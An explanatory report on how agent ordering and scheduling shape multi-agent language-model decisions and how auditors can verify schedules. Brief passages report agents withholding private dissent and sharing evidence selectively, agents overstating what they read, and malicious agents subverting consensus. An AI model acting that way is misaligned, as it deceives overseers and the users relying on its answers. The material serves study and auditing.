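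Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer at the same time without seeing one another's work, and evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores by finding the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores, which limits the effect of a few extreme ones. The answer with the highest combined score wins. The system breaks ties partly based on the latest block in a blockchain, so there is no fixed order to exploit.

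On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader that needed two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needed a simple majority. Jo and Park assumed that the leader's answer was always the worst that could still pass, rather than measuring real leaders, so the comparison shows the harm a bad leader could do instead of the average effect of having a leader. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were malicious. The simulations of leader-based systems assumed that every malicious agent became leader in turn, so the time grew with each one.

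Removing the leader gives more power to the evaluators. In one test with eight honest evaluators, the system withstood six malicious ones, but with seven it chose a malicious worker's answer. The honest evaluators in the same test also ranked a wrong answer above two correct ones.

Timing still matters in DecentLLMs, which assumes a known limit on message delays and sets a deadline for answers. Someone who could delay an honest worker's answer past the deadline could keep it out of consideration. The evaluators also read the answers as a list, and Jo and Park didn't test whether its order affects the scores they give.

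## Which schedules limit herding and keep the benefit of discussion?

The evidence best supports having every agent answer privately, then exchange reasons, and finally vote without seeing a running count. This keeps the earliest answers from shaping all the others, but agents who start with the right answer can still give it up during discussion.

### How many agents should decide alone?

If each agent decides only once, an agent that decides alone gives later agents fresh evidence but can't learn from anyone else. Sgroi (2002) examined this trade-off in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, for a planner who forces some agents to decide early.

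Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, simulated groups whose private signals were right 60% of the time. In a group of 100, it was best to have 30 agents answer independently and show their answers to the other 70. The first 30 were right 60% of the time and the rest about 87%. Making one more agent answer independently would lower that agent's accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so it would raise the group's average accuracy only if each of the remaining 69 gained more than about 0.4 points.

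The table compares the average share of correct answers under three schedules. The figures for the open line, in which everyone sees all earlier choices, follow from the cascade model.

| Group size | Open line | One group held apart | Successive cohorts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 68.0% | 70.3% (10 agents) | 72.4% (7 per cohort) |
| 100 | 68.9% | 79.0% (30 agents) | 81.1% (21 per cohort) |

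The cohorts form a block-sequential schedule, in which agents see answers from earlier cohorts but not from their own. If the first cohort splits almost evenly, members of the second follow their own signals and add new evidence, but if it clearly favours one answer, they copy that answer.

In very long lines, independent agents can become rarer further down the line. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) had the agent in position t follow only its own signal with probability c/t, while the other agents reasoned correctly from everything they saw. With the right c, the chance of error falls in proportion to 1/t, the fastest possible rate. For signals that are 70% accurate, their formula gives a c of about 24. Roughly 110 of the first 1,000 agents then decide alone, and extending the line to 10,000 adds only about 55 more. Peres and colleagues point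 out that wrong cascades remain possible unless some agents ignore the others completely, so making agents slightly overconfident is not enough.

The trade-off largely disappears if agents can give a second round of answers. All 100 agents in the simulated group could first decide alone and then adopt the majority's answer, which would be right about 98% of the time if the agents' errors were independent.

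### Private answers before an exchange

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses this approach. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise over several rounds. In a trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was more accurate.

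In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials that did measure accuracy. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. Fred Woudenberg was more sceptical in his 1991 review. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and suggested that the summary statistics created consensus mainly through pressure to conform. If so, coordinators should send back people's reasons without the average.

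In ChatEval (2023), an early experiment with language models, ChatGPT agents judged chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Their judgements matched human judgements more often when the agents spoke in turn than when they spoke simultaneously. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the questions were so few and the model is so old.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges gave answers before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Individual people improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, and groups using a weighted vote from 45.8% to 65.3%. With language models as judges, no group method significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When similar models deliberated, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true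 in mixed panels, so the choice of agents can matter as much as the schedule.

### Hidden votes and withheld dissent

A private first answer doesn't stop agents from following one another in a later vote. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on graduate-level science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see the running votes and 67.8% when they could. For answers by GPT-5, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Some agents cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it.

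The increase is better evidence of herding than the 54.1% itself, because a good answer is likely to attract both the first vote and later ones. Tian and colleagues conclude that visible votes speed up agreement and can make it premature, but in this comparison they tracked which answers won, not how many were correct. Hiding the authors' names also helped the agents reach a decision. When the names were visible, agents voted for their own answers more often, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

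Hiding votes may also encourage agents to gather their own evidence. *Crowd Learning without Herding* considers people who must pay for evidence and a planner who withholds earlier choices to give them a reason to buy it.

Hidden votes can't help if agents keep their disagreement to themselves during the discussion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, using tasks in which each agent had only some of the clues. In every round, they compared each agent's public answer with its answer to a separate, private query. An agent counted as withholding dissent if it had privately disagreed with the visible majority but then publicly gave the majority's answer.

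In their model, c is the chance that an agent withholds its dissent, a is the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer privately too, and γ is the net rate at which open dissent corrects answers. When only a few agents are right, each round multiplies their number by

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The correct minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, it grows only if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

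Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above this threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to withhold all dissent nearly eliminated the gain. Preventing them from withholding helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't benefit because they already gave the same answers in public and in private.

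Reasoning models withheld less dissent, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more often and tended to share evidence that supported their own answer. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion, but the final answers were not necessarily better, because reasoning can make the initial answers more accurate. Asking agents to post all their clues before anyone recommends an answer would address selective sharing more directly.

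### Reversing the order

Counterbalancing uses opposite orders equally often, so that no agent keeps an advantage from its position. For the averaging agents described earlier, it works perfectly if the group runs twice from the same starting opinions, once in each order. Agent i has weight 2i/(n(n+1)) in the first run and 2(n+1−i)/(n(n+1)) in the reversed run. These weights average to 1/n, so every agent counts equally.

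Reversing the order on alternate passes within one run is much less effective. With three agents, the weights become 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, compared with 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 when the order stays the same. The first pass has already brought the opinions closer together, so the second can't undo most of its effect. Rotating the order between questions balances the agents' influence over many decisions, but each decision still depends on the order used for it.

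Fadel and colleagues used counterbalancing within each agent's update. Each agent answered twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. It changed its stance only if both answers moved it in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two shifts. After ten rounds, the average variance of stances was 0.226, twice the 0.113 in ordinary discussions. The number of runs in which every agent with a stance ended on the same side fell from 53 to 5 out of 108.

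Homogenisation still occurred in most runs. The variance fell to half its initial value in 91 of the 108 runs, compared with 105 without the method, and took about one round longer. Counterbalancing may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also removed names, merged similar arguments, brought back disappearing views and gave some agents a devil's advocate. It also at least doubled the number of replies each agent wrote.

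### Interrupting a speaker

In most debates, an agent that begins with a false premise can finish its whole argument before anyone responds. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda et al., 2026) instead revealed each message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the listeners rated how urgently they needed to speak. If any of them chose to interrupt, the one with the highest rating took over, and the program discarded the rest of the message.

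Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 1,000 multiple-choice questions under this schedule and two others. One used a fixed speaking order. The other let the most urgent agent speak next, but only after the current speaker had finished.

| Initial answers | Fixed order | Most urgent next | With interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

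The fixed order was an unusually difficult comparison because it always put a wrong agent first. The lead of about five to six points over the middle column is a better estimate of what interruptions add.

All three schedules lost some correct majorities. An immediate vote would have returned whatever answer two agents shared at the start, right or wrong. Debate with interruptions is more accurate than an immediate vote only if the majority starts out wrong on more than about 30% of the disputed questions. With the fixed order, that threshold is about 46%.

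Interruptions worked best early. When two agents started out wrong, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener to correct an answer and 7.1% led one to abandon a correct answer. But after about 300 of the 500 tokens (word fragments) allowed per debate, interruptions by agents with wrong answers became more successful than those by agents with correct ones. The method also requires every listener to write a new plan after each sentence, and the token limit didn't include these plans.

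### Slower exchange

Letting people wait before deciding doesn't reliably prevent herding. In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi ran an experiment in which people could delay their decisions at a cost. They benefited from watching others, but early mistakes still led people to herd on the wrong choice. After following a majority that turned out to be wrong, many people waited longer the next time, which Sgroi argues probably made matters worse.

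Exchange can also be slower because agents read fewer messages per round. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, the final variance averaged 0.165 when each agent read about six others in a network with mostly local links, compared with 0.075 when everyone read everyone. Reading fewer messages doesn't fully explain this difference, because the variance was only 0.097 in a network of two loosely connected blocks, where agents read about as many others.

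The groups' variance fell over ten rounds, and 62% to 69% of that fall had happened by the second. A pause later in the discussion would come too late to prevent that early loss.

Fadel and colleagues also had agents write a private reply alongside their public one and encouraged them to trust their own view. Compared with ordinary discussion, the variance of the public replies took about one round longer to halve, but the variance of the private replies halved just as quickly, so agents can disagree in public for longer than they do in private.

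### When should the group stop?

A group can often stop a hidden vote early without losing accuracy. Suppose agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time.

| When voting stops | Average votes needed | Chance of a wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After all eleven votes | 11 | 7.8% |
| When one option has six of eleven | 8.3 | 7.8% |
| When one option leads by three | 6.4 | 7.3% |
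| When one option leads by two | 3.4 | 15.5% |

Stopping once one option has six votes never changes the result, because the remaining votes can't overturn it. Stopping at a lead of three is even faster, provided more agents are available when the vote is close. But if agents can see the count, a lead of three is no more reliable than a lead of two, because a cascade has already started by then.

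The same calculation is too optimistic when agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do. Their votes may quickly give a wrong answer a large lead.

Discussion needs a different rule because a new argument can change votes already cast. In Tian and colleagues' system, any new answer cancels the current vote and lets every agent reconsider. This can delay a decision, but it prevents an early majority from shutting out a late correction. Aegean requires agreement to last for two rounds, which also guards against stopping too soon.

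### Which schedule suits which purpose?

For a **factual question with independent evidence**, agents should answer privately, share their evidence and then vote without seeing the count. Cascade theory and the experiments with people support answering privately first. If the agents hold different clues, they need to share them, because a vote alone can't combine them. The evidence is weaker for language models. The test of hidden votes didn't measure how hiding them affected accuracy, and adding more judges didn't help when the judges were models.

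When a judgement is contested, the system should keep the agents' first private answers and report how far they differ, even if the group later agrees. Counterbalancing can preserve some disagreement for longer, but Fadel and colleagues tested it only on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the views it preserved were better.

In a **task built in steps**, agents can't all start independently because later steps need the results of earlier ones. The pipeline experiments described above support checking each result against its source before passing it on. Interruption is also meant to correct an error before others build on it, but Kimura and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, not on pipelines.

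When a group needs a **decision fast**, it can collect hidden votes in parallel and stop once the result is certain or the lead is large enough. *Division of labor enables efficient collective decision-making under uncertainty* (2026) notes that in a changing environment, the delay from coordinating can outweigh its benefits. The weakness of stopping on a lead is that it assumes agents make errors independently. The lead required depends on how often the agents make the same mistake, so a rule that works for a mixed group may stop too early when the agents are copies of one model.

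## How could an outsider check whether the schedule decided the result?

An outsider checking a group's decision needs to know whether the declared schedule was the one that ran, whether it changed the result, and whether the operator (whoever runs the agents) picked it after seeing results. Records from the run can help show which schedule ran, and rerunning the group in other orders can show whether the order mattered. But the operator may have tried many schedules and published only one run. To rule that out, the operator has to make commitments before the run.

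### Did the declared schedule run?

A transcript can list events in a different order from the one in which they happened. Khan (2026) demonstrated this in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* using LangGraph, a widely used framework for language-model agents. Models had to use five tools that depended on each other to launch a database, from creating it to opening it to live traffic. When a model requested several tools in one message, LangGraph started them all at once, and each took effect when it finished. In 24 of 33 such batches, the tools took effect in a different order from the one the model had requested, and live traffic could reach a database that didn't exist yet. All 33 transcripts showed the requested order, because LangGraph lists results in that order regardless of when the tools finish.

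Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so these numbers don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. The problem also depends on the model, since GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Running the tools one at a time removed the problem.

Agents can also erase each other's contributions. In Letta, another framework, Khan simultaneously asked four agents to add their next step to a shared plan. Over six rounds, agents overwrote 18 of the 24 additions by saving their own versions of the plan. A record of what the agents wrote would still contain all 24, so an auditor also needs to know which version each agent read and saved. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race as two agents reading the same version of a shared text and both saving changes, the second without rereading the text after the first has saved. A program can detect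 this from version numbers alone.

Asking the agents what they read is less reliable. *S-Bus* reports that agents overstated what they had read 32% of the time according to a language-model judge, and 49% according to a human judge.

Nobody knows how common these faults are. Khan searched 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems for agents that had acted on outdated data and found none, but few of those runs involved agents reading and changing the same data.

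### Logical clocks

A logical clock records which messages an agent could have known about when it answered. In Leslie Lamport's 1978 version, each agent keeps a counter, adds one at every event, and attaches the current number to every message it sends. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's. An event therefore has a higher number than any event that could have influenced it.

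A vector clock is a list of counts, one for each agent. Each agent keeps its own copy of the list, adds one to its own entry at every event, and attaches the list to its messages. When an agent receives a message, it first sets each entry to the larger of its own count and the count in the message, then adds one to its own entry.

Suppose A answers and sends its answer to B, which reads it and then answers. C answers without reading anything.

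| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A answers | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B receives A's answer | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B answers | 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| C answers | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

On the Lamport clock, both A's answer and C's have lower numbers than B's, although B saw only A's. The vector clock distinguishes the two cases, because one event could have influenced another only if none of its numbers is higher than the other's corresponding number. A's answer passes this test against B's, but C's fails because its last number is 1 and B's is 0. If the operator had declared a synchronous schedule, B's list would show that B had received A's answer before giving its own.

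Vector clocks show which messages reached an agent, but not where they appeared in the prompt or whether they affected the agent's answer. An auditor also needs the exact text that each agent read. A dishonest operator can still record false clock values or pass an answer to an agent through a channel the clocks don't track.

A run can also be free of conflicts without following the declared order. *CoAgent* (2026) aims for serializability, a standard from database design. A run is serializable if its result matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in some order. Serializability would prevent the lost additions in Letta, but it allows any order. For the copying pair, updating A first and updating B first are both serializable, but they lead to opposite answers.

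### Signed logs, sealed answers and public randomness

These methods rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of texts. Changing a text changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

In an append-only log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change all the later hashes. If an outsider already has a recent hash, the operator can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. Digital signatures also show whose key approved each entry. They are most useful when the agents belong to different parties and each party signs a hash of everything its agent had read before answering. An operator that holds all the keys can sign a false history.

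Even a log that nobody can rewrite may have been false from the start. The operator can leave out events, invent them, or show different logs to different people. Outsiders can detect differing logs by comparing the latest hashes they hold.

**Sealed answers** show that every agent fixed its answer before any agent revealed one. Each agent adds a long random string to its answer and publishes the hash of both. Once every agent has published its hash, the agents reveal their answers and strings, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that they match. Without the random string, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

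Sealing doesn't prove that the agents answered independently. An operator that runs all the agents can let them answer in turn and seal the answers afterward. An agent can also refuse to open its own answer after seeing the others, so the rules need to state in advance what happens if one does.

**Public randomness** can show that nobody chose the order. A randomness beacon publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times, such as once a minute. Before the number appears, the operator publishes the question, the list of agents, the time of the number it will use, and a rule for turning that number into an order. For example, the rule could be to hash the number together with each agent's name and sort the agents by the results. Anyone can then check the order.

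The operator could still abandon a run whose order it dislikes and claim it crashed. A random order can also decide the result. When ten agents take turns averaging, the last to update has ten times the weight of the first, whether or not anyone chose the order.

### Did the schedule change the result?

An auditor can test whether the schedule mattered by rerunning the group with the same agents, instructions and evidence, changing only the order. One rerun with a different answer proves little, because a language model may also change its answer when the order stays the same. The auditor therefore has to check whether two runs with different orders reach different decisions more often than two runs with the same order.

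Moafi and Vashagh measured both for the three-way tree-planting choice described earlier, using ten runs of each order of the reports.

| Model | Disagreement within orders | Disagreement between orders | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

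Pairs of Qwen runs gave different answers 7% of the time when the order was the same and 52% when it differed, so order had a large effect. Pairs of Claude runs gave different answers 27% of the time even when the order was the same. If an auditor reran Claude once in a new order and got a new answer, chance could easily be the reason.

The last column measures how much the order reveals about the decision. If Π is the order and Y the decision, their mutual information is

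I(Π; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Π).

The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p measures in bits how unpredictable the decision is, where p is the probability of each option. H(Y | Π) is the average entropy that remains once the order is known. Suppose two orders are equally likely. If one always leads to "yes" and the other always to "no", the decision has an entropy of 1 bit for someone who doesn't know the order and 0 for someone who does, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both orders lead to "yes" half the time, the mutual information is 0. If one leads to "yes" 90% of the time and the other 10%, it is about 0.53 bits. With three options, it can't exceed about 1.58 bits.

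Small samples make mutual information look too high, because some orders will seem to favour an option by chance. To correct for this, Moafi and Vashagh randomly reassigned the orders to the decisions 999 times and recalculated. The shuffled data still gave about 0.08 to 0.10 bits on average, so chance could account for about half of Terra's 0.15 bits but only a ninth of Qwen's 0.90. The real values were significantly higher than the shuffled ones for all four models (p = 0.001).

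Comparing only the natural order with its reverse can miss the effect. In a smaller test with 15 runs per order, Claude chose the target programme 13 times under the natural order, 14 times under the reverse order, and never under one of the orders in between.

### How many reruns are enough?

To tell a disagreement rate p₁ from a rate p₂, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

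pairs of runs in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If runs disagree 10% of the time within orders and 30% between them, then n = 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04 = 58.8. The auditor needs 59 same-order pairs and 59 different-order pairs, or 236 runs in all.

About 13 pairs per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as Qwen's, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. Detecting a difference as small as Terra's would take about 1,770 pairs per group.

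The formula assumes that each run belongs to only one pair. Ten runs of the same order can form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because one unusual run affects nine of them. The shuffle test avoids this problem by comparing the whole set of runs with shuffled versions of itself.

### What should the auditor compare?

Two runs can reach the same answer from different evidence, so Ren and colleagues, in their study of search agents, also compared the documents each run retrieved. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct documents that only one of the two runs retrieved. If two runs retrieve five documents each and share three, four of the seven distinct documents appear in only one run, so the distance is 4/7, or about 0.57.

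Whether an auditor detects an effect of delivery order can depend on the measure they choose. DeepSeek V4 agents proposed their next step after receiving all the initial documents. On one set of questions, the order in which those documents had arrived added 14.7 percentage points of disagreement between runs about whether to search again, but only 2.0 points about which documents to look for when both runs wanted to search. On another set, it added 3.2 and 6.2 points, respectively.

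An auditor who suspects a particular fault can test it directly. Khan took cases in which an agent had read a shared field before another agent filled it in, then reran the first agent with the missing text included. A reviewer changed its judgement in all 43 cases and an engineer in 18 of 33, with a language-model judge making most of these assessments. An editor, which wrote its own text without relying on the field, changed nothing important in 100 cases. An auditor can therefore find proof in a log that an agent acted on outdated information, even when this made no difference to the agent's decision.

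### Limits of reruns

The number of possible orders grows so fast that auditors usually have to sample them. Six reports can arrive in 720 different orders, so running each order ten times would take 7,200 runs. A random sample is enough to estimate how sensitive the group is to order on average, but it can miss a rare order that changes the result. If one order in a hundred changes the result, a sample of 100 random orders has a 37% chance of missing all such orders. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 orders.

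Reruns of a long debate are expensive. If ten agents each answer five times, 236 reruns require 11,800 answers.

An auditor can test another reading order by rearranging saved reports, because the reports don't depend on who reads them first. But in a debate, a later speaker may have written its message in response to an earlier one. To test another speaking order, the auditor has to run the debate again and generate new messages.

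A rerun also has to match the timing of the original run. If an agent decided after two of six documents had arrived, a rerun that supplies all six at once tests a different decision.

The original conditions may no longer exist, for example if the provider has updated or withdrawn the model, or if a live search now returns different pages. Moafi and Vashagh treated comparisons between runs a month apart as descriptive only. Some software can reproduce a run exactly by reusing the recorded outputs of its models. This helps check what happened, but it can't show what the models would have written if the order had been different.

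Even a perfect set of reruns gives only probabilities. It might show that a group approves a loan 95% of the time with the order used and 20% of the time with a random one. That is strong evidence that the order mattered, but nobody can know what the group would have decided on that occasion with a different order.

### Did the operator pick the schedule after seeing results?

An operator that can try many schedules in private has a good chance of getting the answer it wants. If one schedule in ten gives that answer, the chance that at least one of k random tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% for ten tries and 88% for twenty.

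If an operator tries several orders and publishes only a run that gave the answer they want, that run can pass every check on its records. Its timestamps, signatures and hashes are genuine because the run really happened that way. Even if the order has no effect, the operator can repeat one order until the model's randomness produces that answer.

The best protection is for the operator to register the runs in advance, publishing how many it will make, which beacon numbers will set their orders, and how it will combine the results. The operator then publishes every run, including those that fail. Registration is only useful if outsiders can see every registration, because otherwise the operator can register twenty versions of the same question and mention only one.

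Researchers can also mislead themselves by picking the best of many orders. Suppose order makes no difference and every run has a 30% chance of producing the target answer. If a researcher runs 24 orders ten times each, there is a 69% chance that at least one order will produce the target six or more times. To guard against this, Moafi and Vashagh searched for an order and then tested it on 30 fresh runs. They also fixed and hashed their prompts, reports and candidate orders before collecting the data.

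Without registration, an outsider can still estimate how suspicious a result is. Suppose reruns show that only one order in ten gives the published answer. An honest operator that drew one random order would get that answer 10% of the time, while an operator that wanted it and tried twenty random orders would get it at least once 88% of the time. The result therefore multiplies the odds of such cheating by about 8.8. If the outsider initially put the probability of cheating at 5%, it rises to about 32%, which justifies more questions but is far from proof. For this calculation to hold, the outsider must also have known beforehand which answer the operator wanted, because almost any result can look suspicious if the motive is chosen afterward.

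Registration can't prevent private rehearsals. An operator could test different agents and wordings until it finds a combination that gives the answer it wants under nearly every order, and only then register a run. Reruns would correctly show that the schedule made little difference, because the operator had rigged the choice of agents or wording instead. The model provider's usage records might reveal the rehearsals, but not if the operator runs the model on its own computers.

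### Does the law require a record of message order?

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk AI systems, but that duty did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and some hiring systems. High-risk systems covered by existing EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. Annex III systems already on the market before their start date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

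The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and users monitor the system. It doesn't mention message order, and it lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

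The rule might still cover message order in some systems. In credit decisions simulated by Bajaj and colleagues, the order in which agents spoke changed how many applicants were approved. If a real credit-scoring system behaved this way, a regulator could argue that speaking order was relevant to identifying a risk and belonged in the log. The article's wording leaves this open to interpretation.

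Technical standards may eventually add detail. The draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, notes that events can form "a specific sequence or causal chain". It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked as the approved version should. That could help an auditor check which schedule ran, but it doesn't cover what would have happened under another one. The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists triggers for logging such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and user requests, but message order is not among them. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that neither standard was final in June 2026. CEN plans to publish its standard in May 2027.

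*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls isn't enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In groups of agents, similarly, a timestamp shows when an agent sent a message, but an auditor also needs to know which other agents had received it before they answered.
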